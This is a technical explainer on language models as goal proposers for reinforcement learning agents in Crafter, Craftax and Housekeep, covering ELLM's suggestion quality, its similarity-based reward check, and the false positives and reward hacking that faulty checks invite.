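# Language models as goal proposers for reinforcement learning agents, and how achievements are verified

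## Goals, rewards and achievements in open-ended games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a game. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that total reward rises over many attempts, or episodes. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, which is easy in a game with a score. An open-ended game, where a player may build, farm, explore or fight in any order, has no full list of things worth doing, and writing a reward for each of them by hand takes a lot of work.

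Some researchers have used large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, to propose goals. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced ELLM, a method that gives a language model a description of the agent's situation, uses its replies (such as "chop tree") as goals, and rewards the agent for reaching them. In such systems, the goal proposer is the model that suggests what the agent should try next, and the success check is the procedure that determines whether the agent reached the goal and should be rewarded.

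### Crafter and its faster successors

Much of this research uses Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft built for testing agents. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it. Every episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. At each step, the agent sees a small patch of the map as an image, with its inventory underneath, and picks one of 17 actions. It must keep up its food, water and rest while zombies and skeletons attack it. The episode ends when its health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

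Hafner defined 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table or collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for every health point it regains and minus 0.1 for every one it loses. Researchers call such a reward sparse, because at most 22 steps out of thousands earn the reward for an achievement. Many achievements are prerequisites for others. In *SmartPlay*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) count seven levels in the resulting tree, while Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) count eight in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*.

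Hafner combines the 22 success rates into one score to compare agents. The score is exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1, where sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i in percent. The logarithm favours breadth, so going from 0 to 1 percent on diamonds raises the score far more than going from 90 to 95 percent on wood. Human experts scored 50.5 percent and unlocked all 22 achievements in 5 of 100 recorded games.

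Crafter runs slowly, and Hafner's protocol allows an agent only a million steps. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game to run entirely on a graphics processor, which made it about 250 times faster. They called this version Craftax-Classic. An agent trained on it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reached 90 percent of the maximum reward in 51 minutes. Given a billion steps, the agent reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds and eating a ripe plant. Crafter is therefore hard at a million steps but nearly solved at a billion, so how good a result is depends on how many steps the agent was allowed.

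The same team therefore built a larger game, Craftax, with nine floors, 43 actions and a final boss. Each achievement is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on its difficulty. The paper gives the total as 65 achievements in its text but lists 67, and all 67 are needed to reach the stated maximum of 226 points. After a billion steps, the baseline agents had mastered most of the basic achievements but made no progress in the two hardest categories. Two years later, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) still described Craftax as a game that no existing method had solved.

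### From a tree to a stone

A short chain from Craftax shows what prerequisites involve. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) sets out the rules used here.

The agent starts with nothing. It can collect wood without a tool, gaining one piece each time it faces a tree and uses the general interaction action. With two pieces, it can place a crafting table on the tile in front of it, which uses up both. It must then collect a third piece and return to one of the eight tiles around the table, where it can use that piece to make a wood pickaxe. The same interaction action lets the agent mine a block of stone it is facing, but only if it has the pickaxe in its inventory.

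Hafner specifies that an action in Crafter has no effect if the agent does not meet its requirements, so the agent gets no hint about what went wrong. Wu and colleagues gave language models a manual drawn from Hafner's paper and noted that it omits the amounts of material needed for a table (2 wood) and a furnace (8 stone), which a player has to find out by trying. In Craftax, a furnace requires only one stone, so a language model that remembers one version of the rules may well be wrong about another.

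Success falls quickly along the chain in Hafner's baseline results, all obtained within the million-step limit. PPO and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and plans inside it, trained on the game's own reward. RND had no access to that reward and pursued only novelty.

| Achievement | Random actions | RND | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
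| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |

### Why novelty is not enough

When the game's reward is too sparse to learn from, a training method can generate its own, called an intrinsic reward. Such methods usually reward novelty. Random network distillation (RND) does this with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers. Its error is small on familiar observations and large on new ones, and the agent receives the error as reward. Related methods reward the agent when a model of the game fails to predict what happens next.

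Du and colleagues restate the standard objection to rewarding novelty. Television static and the leaves moving on a tree never repeat, so an agent rewarded for novelty can watch them forever and learn nothing useful. Crafter plausibly has a similar problem. Each episode has a new map, so an agent that merely wanders keeps seeing new arrangements of grass and water, while turning two wood into a table changes only a few pixels.

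Hafner's figures fit this account. RND agents collected wood twice as often as agents acting at random, but reached stone in 0.6 percent of episodes. Their overall score was 2.0 percent, compared with 1.6 for random actions and 10.0 for DreamerV2, and late in training they earned less of the game's reward than random play (0.7 against 2.1). This is weak evidence against novelty rewards in general, because Hafner ran RND with settings meant for Atari games and for only a million steps.

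In a harder test, on Craftax, Matthews and colleagues added three kinds of novelty bonus to the game's reward and trained agents for a billion steps. None of the bonuses helped. One, which rewards the agent for moving away from what it has already seen in the current episode, lowered the total reward considerably, though agents with that bonus ate ripe plants more often than any others. The team suspects that the game's reward was already dense enough to learn from and that the bonus was a distraction. That explanation has little bearing on training with no game reward at all, which is ELLM's setting. In that setting, using a version of Crafter with many extra useless actions such as "eat zombie", Du and colleagues found that novelty-driven agents averaged fewer than three achievements per episode. Novelty alone doesn't indicate which new things are worth having. ELLM is based on the hope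 that text written by people contains this information.

### Choosing goals and rewarding them

To pursue many goals with one agent, researchers commonly give the goal to the policy as an extra input. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. With "collect wood" as the goal the agent should head for the trees, and with "drink water" for the lake. Qi and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

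J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, g, aₜ) ], with g drawn from p_g.

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two functions in this formula must be specified. The distribution of goals, p_g, determines what the agent practises, and r determines what earns reward once a goal is set. ELLM uses a language model for p_g and a comparison of texts for r. The policy need not see the goal, and Du and colleagues found no significant advantage in showing it the goal during this first phase of training.

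Goal selection and success checking can each fail while the other works. Pappalardo and colleagues checked success directly against the game state, so their rewards were exact. Yet agents that trained on a single hard goal for the full run of about 1.5 billion steps had zero success at the end, whether the goal was reaching the Dungeon, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 wood or placing a furnace. The same kind of learner placed the furnace in 79 percent of episodes when it also practised other well-chosen goals. ELLM had a different problem with goal selection, as its language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues call this a false negative, but it is an omission by the proposer, since the success check was never applied to that goal.

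Training can also fail when the proposed goals are good but the check is faulty. If the proposer suggests "collect stone" at the right moment, but the check rewards any blow against a stone block, the agent will learn to hit stone with its bare hands, and better suggestions will not fix this.

Hindsight relabelling, a common technique, makes the check matter even more. The algorithm replaces the goal that the agent was pursuing with another and recomputes the reward. Matthews and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, give the example of someone who sets out for the supermarket and passes the dentist on the way. The trip can later serve as a lesson in reaching the dentist. The technique therefore relies on the check for goals that nobody had set, and a faulty check can corrupt what the agent learns about all of them. In their own experiments, the team avoided this risk by using goals that a program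 can verify from a single observation, 512 in Craftax and 136 in Craftax-Classic. They also set the agent only goals that it had already reached at least once, perhaps by accident.

### Feasible goals and sensible goals

"Is this goal feasible?" runs together three different questions:

1. Do the rules of the game ever allow it? If they do not, the goal is impossible.
2. Does the present situation allow it, with the objects and items now at hand? A goal that passes is context-sensitive. Du and colleagues' example is chopping a tree only if a tree is in view.
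3. Can this learner, at its present level, learn it by practising it? Pappalardo and colleagues warn the language model in their prompt that being achievable in principle is not sufficient. An untrained agent must stumble on the reward often enough for practice to take hold.

A common-sense goal is one that makes sense in the world and that a person might plausibly want, such as drinking water. If an untrained agent starts an episode empty-handed, with a tree on one side and lava on the other, walking into the lava would not be a common-sense goal.

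| Goal | Do the rules ever allow it? | Possible right now? | Learnable yet? | Common sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make a wood pickaxe | Yes | No: no wood, no table | Barely: 0.3% of random episodes | Yes |
| Hold 64 wood | Yes | Yes: trees need no tool | No | Yes |
| Walk into lava | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build a house | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes |
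| Drink a tree | No | No | No | No |

Collecting 64 wood is the clearest example of a goal that is available to the agent but still too hard for it. The only obstacle is that the single reward comes after 64 successful cuts.

Whether the pickaxe is a bad suggestion depends on how long the agent has to pursue it. ELLM compares its goals with one step of play at a time, so a goal with a missing ingredient cannot earn a reward at that step. In Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments, the agent keeps one goal for an episode of up to 4,096 steps, so it has time to fetch the wood as part of the task.

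Whether an agent can build a house in Crafter depends on the goal's success condition, the exact state or event that counts as reaching the goal. Du and colleagues give "build a house" as an example of a goal that Crafter's physics does not allow. But Hafner lists houses among the things that agents built there, and describes an agent that dug caves and closed the entrances with stones. The game has no action for making a house, but it does let a player place stone blocks.

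Drinking a tree, one of the entries in the table, has no effect, but an agent can still be rewarded for attempting it. Du and colleagues changed Crafter's actions to allow the attempt, and one of their comparison agents received a reward for making it while facing a tree. They designed that agent's reward to ignore common sense, but a check can also reward such attempts by accident.

### When the check is wrong

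A false positive is a reward for a goal that the agent did not reach. Suppose the goal is "place crafting table" and the agent chooses the action for placing one when it has no wood. The action has no effect in Crafter, but a check that looks only at the chosen action still rewards the agent. A false negative is a reward withheld for a goal that the agent did reach. Suppose the goal is "build a workbench" and the agent places a table. A check that looks for the words of the goal in a description of the step gives no reward, because the wording differs.

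Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the check without doing what the goal intended. Under the first of those faulty checks, an agent could learn to choose the table action repeatedly without any wood, since gathering wood takes time and adds nothing to its reward. The agent learns this behavior from many false positives, each of which rewards it by mistake.

A check can also work as written and still fail to measure the intended skill. Hafner describes one Crafter achievement as waking up safely after sleeping. Agents acting at random unlocked it in 93.6 percent of episodes and human experts in 73 percent, so it does not measure skill at finding shelter. Other parts of Crafter's reward are harder to exploit. The agent earns nothing for unlocking the same achievement again in an episode, and losing health and then recovering it gives a net reward of zero.

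False positives are usually more dangerous than false negatives in a sparse-reward game, because the check runs at every step and real successes are rare. A check that wrongly reports success on one step in a thousand produces about ten false reports in a 10,000-step episode, during which the agent might truly reach the goal once. Limiting the reward to once per episode does not solve this, since a false report will probably come first and the real achievement will then earn nothing. By contrast, a check that misses half of all real successes still rewards the agent only for reaching the goal. False negatives do lasting harm when the check misses the same goal every time, because the agent then has no reason to learn that goal.

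## ELLM in Crafter: what the language model suggested

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) is the founding experiment in using language models to propose goals. Du and colleagues trained agents whose only reward came from reaching goals that a language model suggested, and they sorted the suggestions to see how many made sense. They used two OpenAI models, Codex in Crafter and text-davinci-002 in a household simulator called Housekeep. Newer models have superseded both, so the error rates below are a poor guide to what a current model would suggest. Later systems still use ELLM's loop of suggesting goals and rewarding agents for reaching them.

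### The loop

ELLM repeats the same steps at every moment of play.

1. A captioner, here a hand-written program with access to the simulator's internal state, describes the situation by filling in a template. The caption names the kinds of object in view, the object the agent is facing, the items in its inventory and any need that has fallen below its maximum, such as hunger. It gives no counts or positions for the objects.
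2. The language model receives the caption inside a prompt and replies with a short list of goals.
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. The agent acts. Its policy takes in the game image and a numerical encoding of the caption, and in one variant an encoding of the remaining goals as well.
5. A second captioner describes the step just taken, in words such as "eat cow". If that description is close enough in meaning to one of the goals, the agent earns a reward.

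A standard learning algorithm called DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, then updates the agent.

The short prompt in the second step introduces a player in an unnamed game, lists eight valid verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine) and ends by asking what to do. Du and colleagues put two worked examples before the question to keep the replies in a consistent format. In the first, the player sees a plant, a tree and a skeleton, and the suggested goals are to eat the plant, chop the tree and attack the skeleton. The second adds four more goals, such as drinking water. The prompt has no list of nouns, so the model must take the objects from the caption or from what it learned in training.

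Each query takes 0.02 seconds, and over a run of 5 million steps the queries add up to 27 hours of waiting and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues therefore stored each reply and reused it in later runs, and by the end of the project they made almost no new queries. Because a stored reply never changes, a goal missing from it probably stays missing every time the agent returns to that situation.

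ELLM can get goals from the language model in two ways. In the open-ended form, which Du and colleagues used in Crafter, the model generates goals freely. In the closed form, a program asks the model a yes/no question about each candidate goal and accepts the goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". Someone must list the candidates in advance, which is practical only where the list has a natural limit. The closed form checks every candidate on the list, so it can't overlook one, though the model may still reject a goal wrongly.

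### From 17 actions to 260

Crafter's original 17 actions have a good deal of human knowledge built in. A single action, "do", attacks if the agent is facing a zombie and eats if it is facing a plant, so the agent never has to learn which verb suits which object. Du and colleagues removed this help by replacing "do" with pairs of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions to 260. Most of the pairs are useless, such as drinking a furnace or attacking water.

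Du and colleagues made the change because a language model's knowledge of which actions are sensible helps little when nearly all of them are. But the change also favours ELLM in the comparison, since the experimenters added the nonsense actions that the language model then helped the agent avoid. They acknowledge that the method is less helpful in environments that leave little room for goal-based exploration. When Qi and colleagues later reran ELLM with a newer model on Craftax-Classic, which has the ordinary 17 actions, it scored 28.4 percent against 24.8 percent for plain PPO, a gap smaller than the spread between PPO runs.

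Two other changes made the game easier for every agent. A table required one piece of wood instead of the original game's two, and the agent did more damage to enemies. Du and colleagues repeated the training without these simplifications and found that the results changed only slightly and the methods ranked in the same order.

### Sorting the suggestions

Du and colleagues wanted goals that were diverse, sensitive to common sense and sensitive to context. Diversity matters because an agent that has practised many things is more likely to have practised something close to a later task. The other two properties are as defined earlier, except that Du and colleagues count feasibility as part of common sense. A language model might propose diverse goals that respect common sense with no information about the game in progress, but it needs the caption to fit them to the context.

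The team sorted Codex's suggestions in Crafter into four groups.

| Category | Examples | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|---:|
| Good | chop tree; attack skeleton; place plant | 64.9% |
| Context-insensitive | make crafting table without wood; mine stone without a pickaxe, or away from stone | 13.6% |
| Common-sense-insensitive | mine grass; make diamond; attack plant | 16.4% |
| Impossible | make path; make wood; place lava | 5.0% |

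Crafter allows neither making a diamond nor making wood, yet the paper counts the first as a lapse of common sense and the second as impossible. The action list probably explains the difference. It contains the noun "diamond", so an agent can at least attempt to make one, but it has no "wood", "path" or "lava". It also lacks "house", the example of an impossible goal in the paper's main text. In practice, "impossible" seems to mean that no action matches the goal. Such goals are harmless because the agent can never earn the reward for them.

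The context-insensitive group has a more serious problem, because it combines two different mistakes. One is suggesting a goal when the object it needs is absent, such as "mine stone" with no stone nearby. The agent can fix this by walking to some stone, and the mistake suggests that Codex misread a short list of visible things. The other is suggesting a goal before its prerequisites are met, such as "mine stone" beside a rock face when the agent has no pickaxe. The agent must then collect wood, build a table, collect more wood and make a pickaxe. This mistake suggests that Codex lacked the recipe or failed to use it. Du and colleagues report a single figure for both mistakes, 13.6 percent, which doesn't show which weakness Codex had.

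The prompt also contributed to the 64.9 percent figure. Du and colleagues report that Codex made 51 different suggestions, of which 15 were good, and that 7 of those 15 were already in the prompt's two worked examples. The researchers had therefore supplied almost half of the good suggestions themselves. Only 29 percent of the different suggestions were good, compared with 65 percent of all suggestions, so Codex must have repeated the good ones far more often, on average, than the bad ones.

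### What the agents learned

In this first phase, without the game's own reward, Du and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of different Crafter achievements an agent unlocked per episode. ELLM agents reached about 6, agents that pursued only novelty stayed below 3, and an oracle reached 9. The oracle replaced the language model with a perfect list of the sensible goals available at each step, and the text comparison with an exact check. The gap between 6 and 9 therefore reflects the effects of both bad suggestions and bad checking, which the experiment does not separate.

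The novelty-seeking agent mentioned earlier, which could be rewarded for drinking a tree, earned a reward the first time in each episode that it carried out any verb and noun pair in front of the right object. Its hard-coded check applied this rule exactly. Apart from the check, it differed from ELLM mainly in having no language model to narrow the list of goals. It still did worse than ELLM, whose check made many errors, which is good evidence that ELLM did better because of its choice of goals, at least in a game with 260 actions. The other novelty methods were RND, described earlier, and APT, which rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it has recently stored.

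Rewarding each goal only once per episode was essential. When Du and colleagues dropped this rule, the agents learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and stopped exploring, as one would expect of any learner that can earn the same reward by chopping another tree or by searching for something new.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the first phase helped with seven later tasks that had their own rewards: placing a table, attacking a cow, making a wood sword, mining stone, chopping four trees in a row, collecting water and then chopping grass, and planting two plants side by side. Continuing to train the same agent on the new reward worked badly for every method. The agents often unlearned what they knew, including how to move around. The team attributes this to rewards becoming much rarer. An agent trained to predict frequent rewards gets less than it predicted from its usual actions,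 so it stops taking them.

Transfer worked better when Du and colleagues trained a new DQN agent from scratch and replaced half of the random actions it took to explore with actions chosen by the earlier agent. On average, the version of ELLM that sees its goals did best, and ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. This result is weaker because the goal-seeing agents received the sequence of subgoals for each task, which is valuable information in itself, and because results varied widely between tasks and even between repeated runs. Every method failed at mining stone when only the finished task earned a reward, so the team added rewards for the steps along the way.

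### Housekeep: yes or no

The second environment, Housekeep, tests the closed form. It is a simulated home in which a robot must put misplaced objects where they belong, without instructions. Its makers asked many people where things should go and used their answers as the standard for correct placement. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each a single room with five misplaced objects, such as a vase, a lamp and some herring fillets. The robot can move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up or place an object, so no action has a meaning like "eat cow".

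A program queried text-davinci-002 on whether each object belonged in or on each possible location. Accepted pairs became goals to pick up a misplaced object and then put it down in an accepted location. The results below show how well the model's answers agreed with the human standard.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct placements accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
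| Wrong placements rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

Because wrong placements far outnumber correct ones, the rates in the second row still allow many mistaken goals. Suppose a room has 8 correct pairs and 80 wrong ones. At the rates for Task 2, the model would accept 7 of the correct pairs and about 8 of the wrong ones, so roughly half of the resulting goals would be mistakes. The percentages in the first row are noisy because they come from few cases. Some of the disagreements are also a matter of taste. The model put a vase on the living room table and declined to store a pan in the living room cabinet, and the human standard differed on both.

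During the first phase, ELLM agents placed more objects correctly than the other agents in three of the four tasks. Their lead was large in the first two, where the model had accepted most of the correct placements. Du and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model's accuracy, but four tasks, each with its own objects, are suggestive evidence at most. The explanation does make sense, because the robot can reach wrong goals in Housekeep. If the model accepts the sink as a place for a vase, the robot can put the vase there and collect the reward.

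### The missing wood pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues mention this in only one sentence of their discussion, as an example of how a gap in the model's suggestions can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill, but 11 of the 22 achievements require the pickaxe, counting the pickaxe itself. It gives access to coal and stone. Stone is needed for the furnace and stone tools, the stone pickaxe for collecting iron, and the iron pickaxe for collecting diamonds. An ELLM agent could still make a wood pickaxe by accident, but it would get no reward for doing so and would have no reason to do it again.

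The missing pickaxe does not fully explain the difference between ELLM and the oracle. Agents can reach eleven achievements without it, but ELLM agents averaged about six. They also rarely learned to make a wood sword, which also requires a table and wood. Even so, extra training was unlikely to take agents past eleven achievements without the pickaxe.

Du and colleagues attribute errors like Codex's omission of the wood pickaxe to missing knowledge of the particular game. The prompt may also have contributed. Neither of its examples includes anything made at a table, and each suggested goal involves something the player can see or is carrying, unlike a pickaxe that hasn't been made yet. But this can't fully explain the omission, because Codex did suggest making a crafting table, sometimes when the agent had no wood. The prompt also didn't mention that the game resembles Minecraft, where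 a wood pickaxe is the first tool every player makes. With yes/no questions, a program working through the list of 260 actions would have had to ask about the pickaxe, because "make wood pickaxe" was on the list.

As remedies, Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty reward, so that the agent has some reason to try things the model never mentions, including past achievements or the game's rules in the prompt, or training the model further on the game itself. Later work suggests that the knowledge is easy to obtain. *Mars* (2024), which introduces a test environment built on Crafter, includes a quiz of 72 multiple-choice questions about the original game's rules, and GPT-4 answered 81 percent correctly. However, picking a rule from a list is easier than bringing it up unprompted at the right moment.

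A more recent planner does propose the pickaxe. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent receives "Make Wood Pickaxe" as a subgoal, gathers enough wood for a table and the pickaxe, and makes the pickaxe. A language model also reviews several draft plans for skipped prerequisites and refines them. In one published example, it faults a plan for including iron without a furnace, and the final plan puts the furnace before the iron. Skipped prerequisites are a real kind of error, but the language model got the recipe slightly wrong, since Crafter requires a stone pickaxe to mine iron and a furnace to make iron tools.

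### Fewer good suggestions, similar learning

The second puzzle, from an appendix, is that the agents explored about as well with a prompt that produced much worse suggestions. Because the worked examples had supplied so many of the good goals, Du and colleagues tried a prompt with a single example containing two goals. To compensate, they added nine written instructions, including to avoid impossible or undesirable suggestions and to draw on knowledge of Minecraft. Good suggestions fell from 64.9 to 34.1 percent and impossible ones rose from 5.0 to 24.5 percent, perhaps because the mention of Minecraft brought in things that Crafter lacks. Context-insensitive suggestions rose to 21.0 percent and common-sense-insensitive ones to 20.5 percent.

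Du and colleagues call this a preliminary experiment and conclude only that the accuracy of suggestions is "not perfectly correlated with success". ELLM's reward scheme makes the result less surprising. At each step, the agent earns the reward for whichever suggestion best matches what it did, so useless suggestions do not reduce the reward for useful ones. An impossible goal never earns a reward, and a goal whose object is out of sight can hardly earn one at that step. Most of the additional bad suggestions therefore had no effect. The agent needs each useful goal to be suggested at some point when it can be reached, so a list that is one-third good and includes the pickaxe would be better than one that is two-thirds good and omits it.

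This also explains why accuracy appears to matter more in Housekeep, where the robot can carry out a mistaken goal. Bad suggestions do harm when an agent can achieve them, or when the check rewards the agent for them anyway, as happened with some senseless suggestions in Crafter. Accuracy also matters in Crafter. Du and colleagues chose Codex because smaller GPT-3 models had led to worse performance in their first trials.

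### Later counts with newer models

Two teams have since sorted suggestions in Crafter in a similar way. Their categories differ from ELLM's and from each other's, despite the similar names.

Zhang and Lu (2023), in *AdaRefiner*, placed a small language model between the agent and GPT-4. The small model summarises the situation and how well the agent has been following advice, and GPT-4 uses the summary to suggest goals. In 500 samples, they judged 83.8 percent of the suggestions reasonable, 12.8 percent lacking in common sense and 3.4 percent impossible. "Impossible" here includes goals for which the agent lacks the resources, so the closest figure for ELLM is the sum of its context-insensitive and impossible groups, 18.6 percent. The lower figure for AdaRefiner may partly reflect a change in the form of the goals. One published suggestion is to build a shelter from stone, collect food and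 drink, and avoid combat, and such vague advice is seldom impossible. The meaning of "no common sense" also changed, to imprudence, such as picking a fight when health is low. Zhang and Lu concede that the sorting may be subjective.

For the other count, in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for five goals every ten steps and used a script to sort the replies, with a million training samples for each model. They call a goal common-sense-insensitive if it is never possible in the game. Their example is "make path", which Du and colleagues had classed as "impossible". They also measured novelty, counting a goal as novel if its prerequisites are in place and the agent has not yet reached it in the current episode.

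| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| Not possible in the present situation | 20.6% | 38.8% |
| Never possible | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Agent's Crafter score after 1 million steps | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Agent's Crafter score after 5 million steps | 37.6% | 38.1% |

GPT-4, the stronger model, made nearly twice as many suggestions as GPT-3.5 that the agent could not carry out at the time. Its agents still did slightly better, though the difference after 5 million steps is well within the spread between runs. The first row of the table gives a plausible reason. GPT-3.5 mostly suggested things that the agent could do but had already done. GPT-4 suggested something both possible and new more than twice as often, and only such suggestions can help an agent learn under a once-per-episode rule. ELLM's count favors cautious suggestions, so it would wrongly rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

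When Liu and colleagues asked for goals without telling the model anything about the agent's situation, performance in Crafter fell significantly, but the agents did somewhat better than several recent methods. The model's suggestions were still sometimes reasonable.

The same team also sorted 5,120 of GPT-4's goals in Minecraft, this time by hand. Only 7.7 percent were impossible in the present situation and 0.5 percent impossible in general, while 73.6 percent were novel. Minecraft is far more complicated than Crafter, so if complexity alone caused the errors, there should have been more of them in Minecraft. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason is the amount of text about Minecraft in the model's training data. If they are right, many of the errors in Crafter occur because it is a small game that resembles Minecraft but differs in the details. The change from a script to human judges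 may also account for part of the difference.

None of these counts covers a model newer than GPT-4, and there does not seem to be a comparable count for a current model. Qi and colleagues reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, but they report scores and success rates without classifying the suggestions. Mantiuk and Grotehans published a student reimplementation that uses the small open model Mistral 7B, and their notes describe its settings but not how many of its goals made sense.

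## ELLM's reward check and how it paid for the wrong things

A bad suggestion does harm mostly when the success check rewards it. In Crafter, ELLM's check rewarded many things that no player would want and a few that never happened. Some of the errors came from the rule for when an action counts as successful. Others came from the text comparison that matches the agent's action to a goal, and these became serious only when the researchers replaced their hand-written captions with captions from a trained model.

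### Matching a caption to a goal

SentenceBERT, a small language model, turns the caption of each step, such as "chop tree", and each suggested goal into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Du and colleagues compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

Here c is the caption, g is the goal, E(·) is the embedding of a text and ‖·‖ is the length of an embedding. If one pictures the two embeddings as arrows, Δ is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical texts give 1 and unrelated ones give a value near 0. When the language model has suggested goals g₁ to gₖ, the reward for the step is

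r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this maximum is greater than T, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is the maximum similarity between the caption and any goal, so at each step the agent receives a reward for at most one goal, the one closest to the caption. Every exact match earns 1, however hard the goal was to reach.

The threshold T sets how loose a match may be. A language model that writes freely might suggest "cut down the tree", and the check should recognise "chop tree" as the same thing. In their reimplementation, Mantiuk and Grotehans set T to 0.99, which probably excludes almost everything but identical wording. Such a strict threshold is workable because the prompt's examples lead the model to reply in the game's own phrases. The captions use that form too, so comparing the texts should cause few errors.

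### Attempts that counted as successes

As defined, ELLM's captioner takes the observation before the step, the action, and the observation afterwards, so it could describe what changed. But the captioner that Du and colleagues wrote for Crafter uses only the action's label, which it maps to a fixed phrase such as "eat cow". Their program counts an action as successful if the agent attempted it in front of the right object, without checking the result.

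Suppose the language model has suggested "mine stone" to an agent that is facing a block of stone but lacks the pickaxe needed to mine it. The agent chooses the action "mine stone", and nothing happens in the game. It still earns the full reward, because it is facing stone and the caption "mine stone" matches the goal exactly. Du and colleagues acknowledge this error in an appendix and give the same example.

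ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode, which makes the error worse because a rewarded attempt presumably counts as reaching the goal. If so, an agent that later returns with a pickaxe and actually mines the stone gets no reward. Codex never suggested the wood pickaxe, so a reward for mining stone would have been one of the few remaining reasons to make one, though it may have been too distant to learn from.

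The problem is milder in fighting. A single blow satisfies "attack zombie", whereas Hafner's achievement requires defeating the zombie by reducing its health to zero. Rewarding one blow isn't strictly a false positive, because the agent did attack, but ELLM stops rewarding the agent before the event that counts as an achievement. Du and colleagues had made the agent's blows stronger, which narrows the gap.

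Mantiuk and Grotehans relaxed the rule further. Their program can check that the agent is facing the object named in its action, but they turn this check off whenever a language model supplies the goals, reasoning that the model should suggest only sensible goals that fit the situation. This relies heavily on the goal proposer. Some of Codex's suggestions did not fit the situation, and without the check an agent could earn a reward for "mine stone" in an open field.

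For Housekeep, Du and colleagues wrote a captioner that uses the simulator's labels for visible objects to report where each one is after the robot acts. If the robot tries to put a vase on a shelf and fails, the vase is still in its gripper, so the caption doesn't match the goal. The goals also have preconditions. "Pick up the vase" is available only if the vase is not already in a place that the language model accepted, and "put the vase on the shelf" only if the robot is holding the vase. A check on the final state alone would reward the robot for a vase that had been on the shelf all along.

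In Housekeep, a mistaken reward comes from a mistaken suggestion and the robot has at least done what the goal describes, whereas in Crafter an agent can receive a reward for something that did not happen.

### Which suggestions earned rewards

For both of their prompts, Du and colleagues sorted the rewarded goals into the same four groups as the suggestions. Each ratio in the table below is a group's share of rewards divided by its share of suggestions. A ratio above 1 means that the group's suggestions earned rewards more often than average.

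| | Suggested, first prompt | Rewarded | Ratio | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 1.02 | 34.1% | 44.4% | 1.30 |
| Context-insensitive | 13.6% | 1.1% | 0.08 | 21.0% | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| Common-sense-insensitive | 16.4% | 32.4% | 1.98 | 20.5% | 54.8% | 2.67 |
| Impossible | 5.0% | 0% | 0 | 24.5% | 0% | 0 |

About a third of rewards under the first prompt and more than half under the second went to nonsensical goals such as "mine grass".

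The check filters the language model's proposals by rewarding the agent only for proposed goals that it can attempt in front of the right object. This stops every impossible goal and most context-insensitive ones. The few context-insensitive goals that get through are those where the object is present but a prerequisite is missing, such as mining stone without a pickaxe. "Mine grass" passes easily because grass is nearly everywhere and the attempt needs no tool or material.

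A short calculation shows how little this filter changed between the prompts. If group k makes up a share sₖ of the suggestions and its suggestions earn rewards at a relative rate wₖ, its share of the rewards is

sₖwₖ / Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ.

If we use the first prompt's ratios as the rates wₖ, we would expect the second prompt's suggestions to lead to 52.5 percent of rewards going to common-sense-insensitive goals, 45.3 percent to good ones and 2.2 percent to context-insensitive ones. The actual figures were 54.8, 44.4 and 0.8 percent, so nearly all of the increase in the share of rewards for common-sense-insensitive goals came from the change in suggestions. The second prompt produced far fewer good goals and far more impossible and context-insensitive ones, which the filter removed, so common-sense-insensitive goals made up more of what was left.

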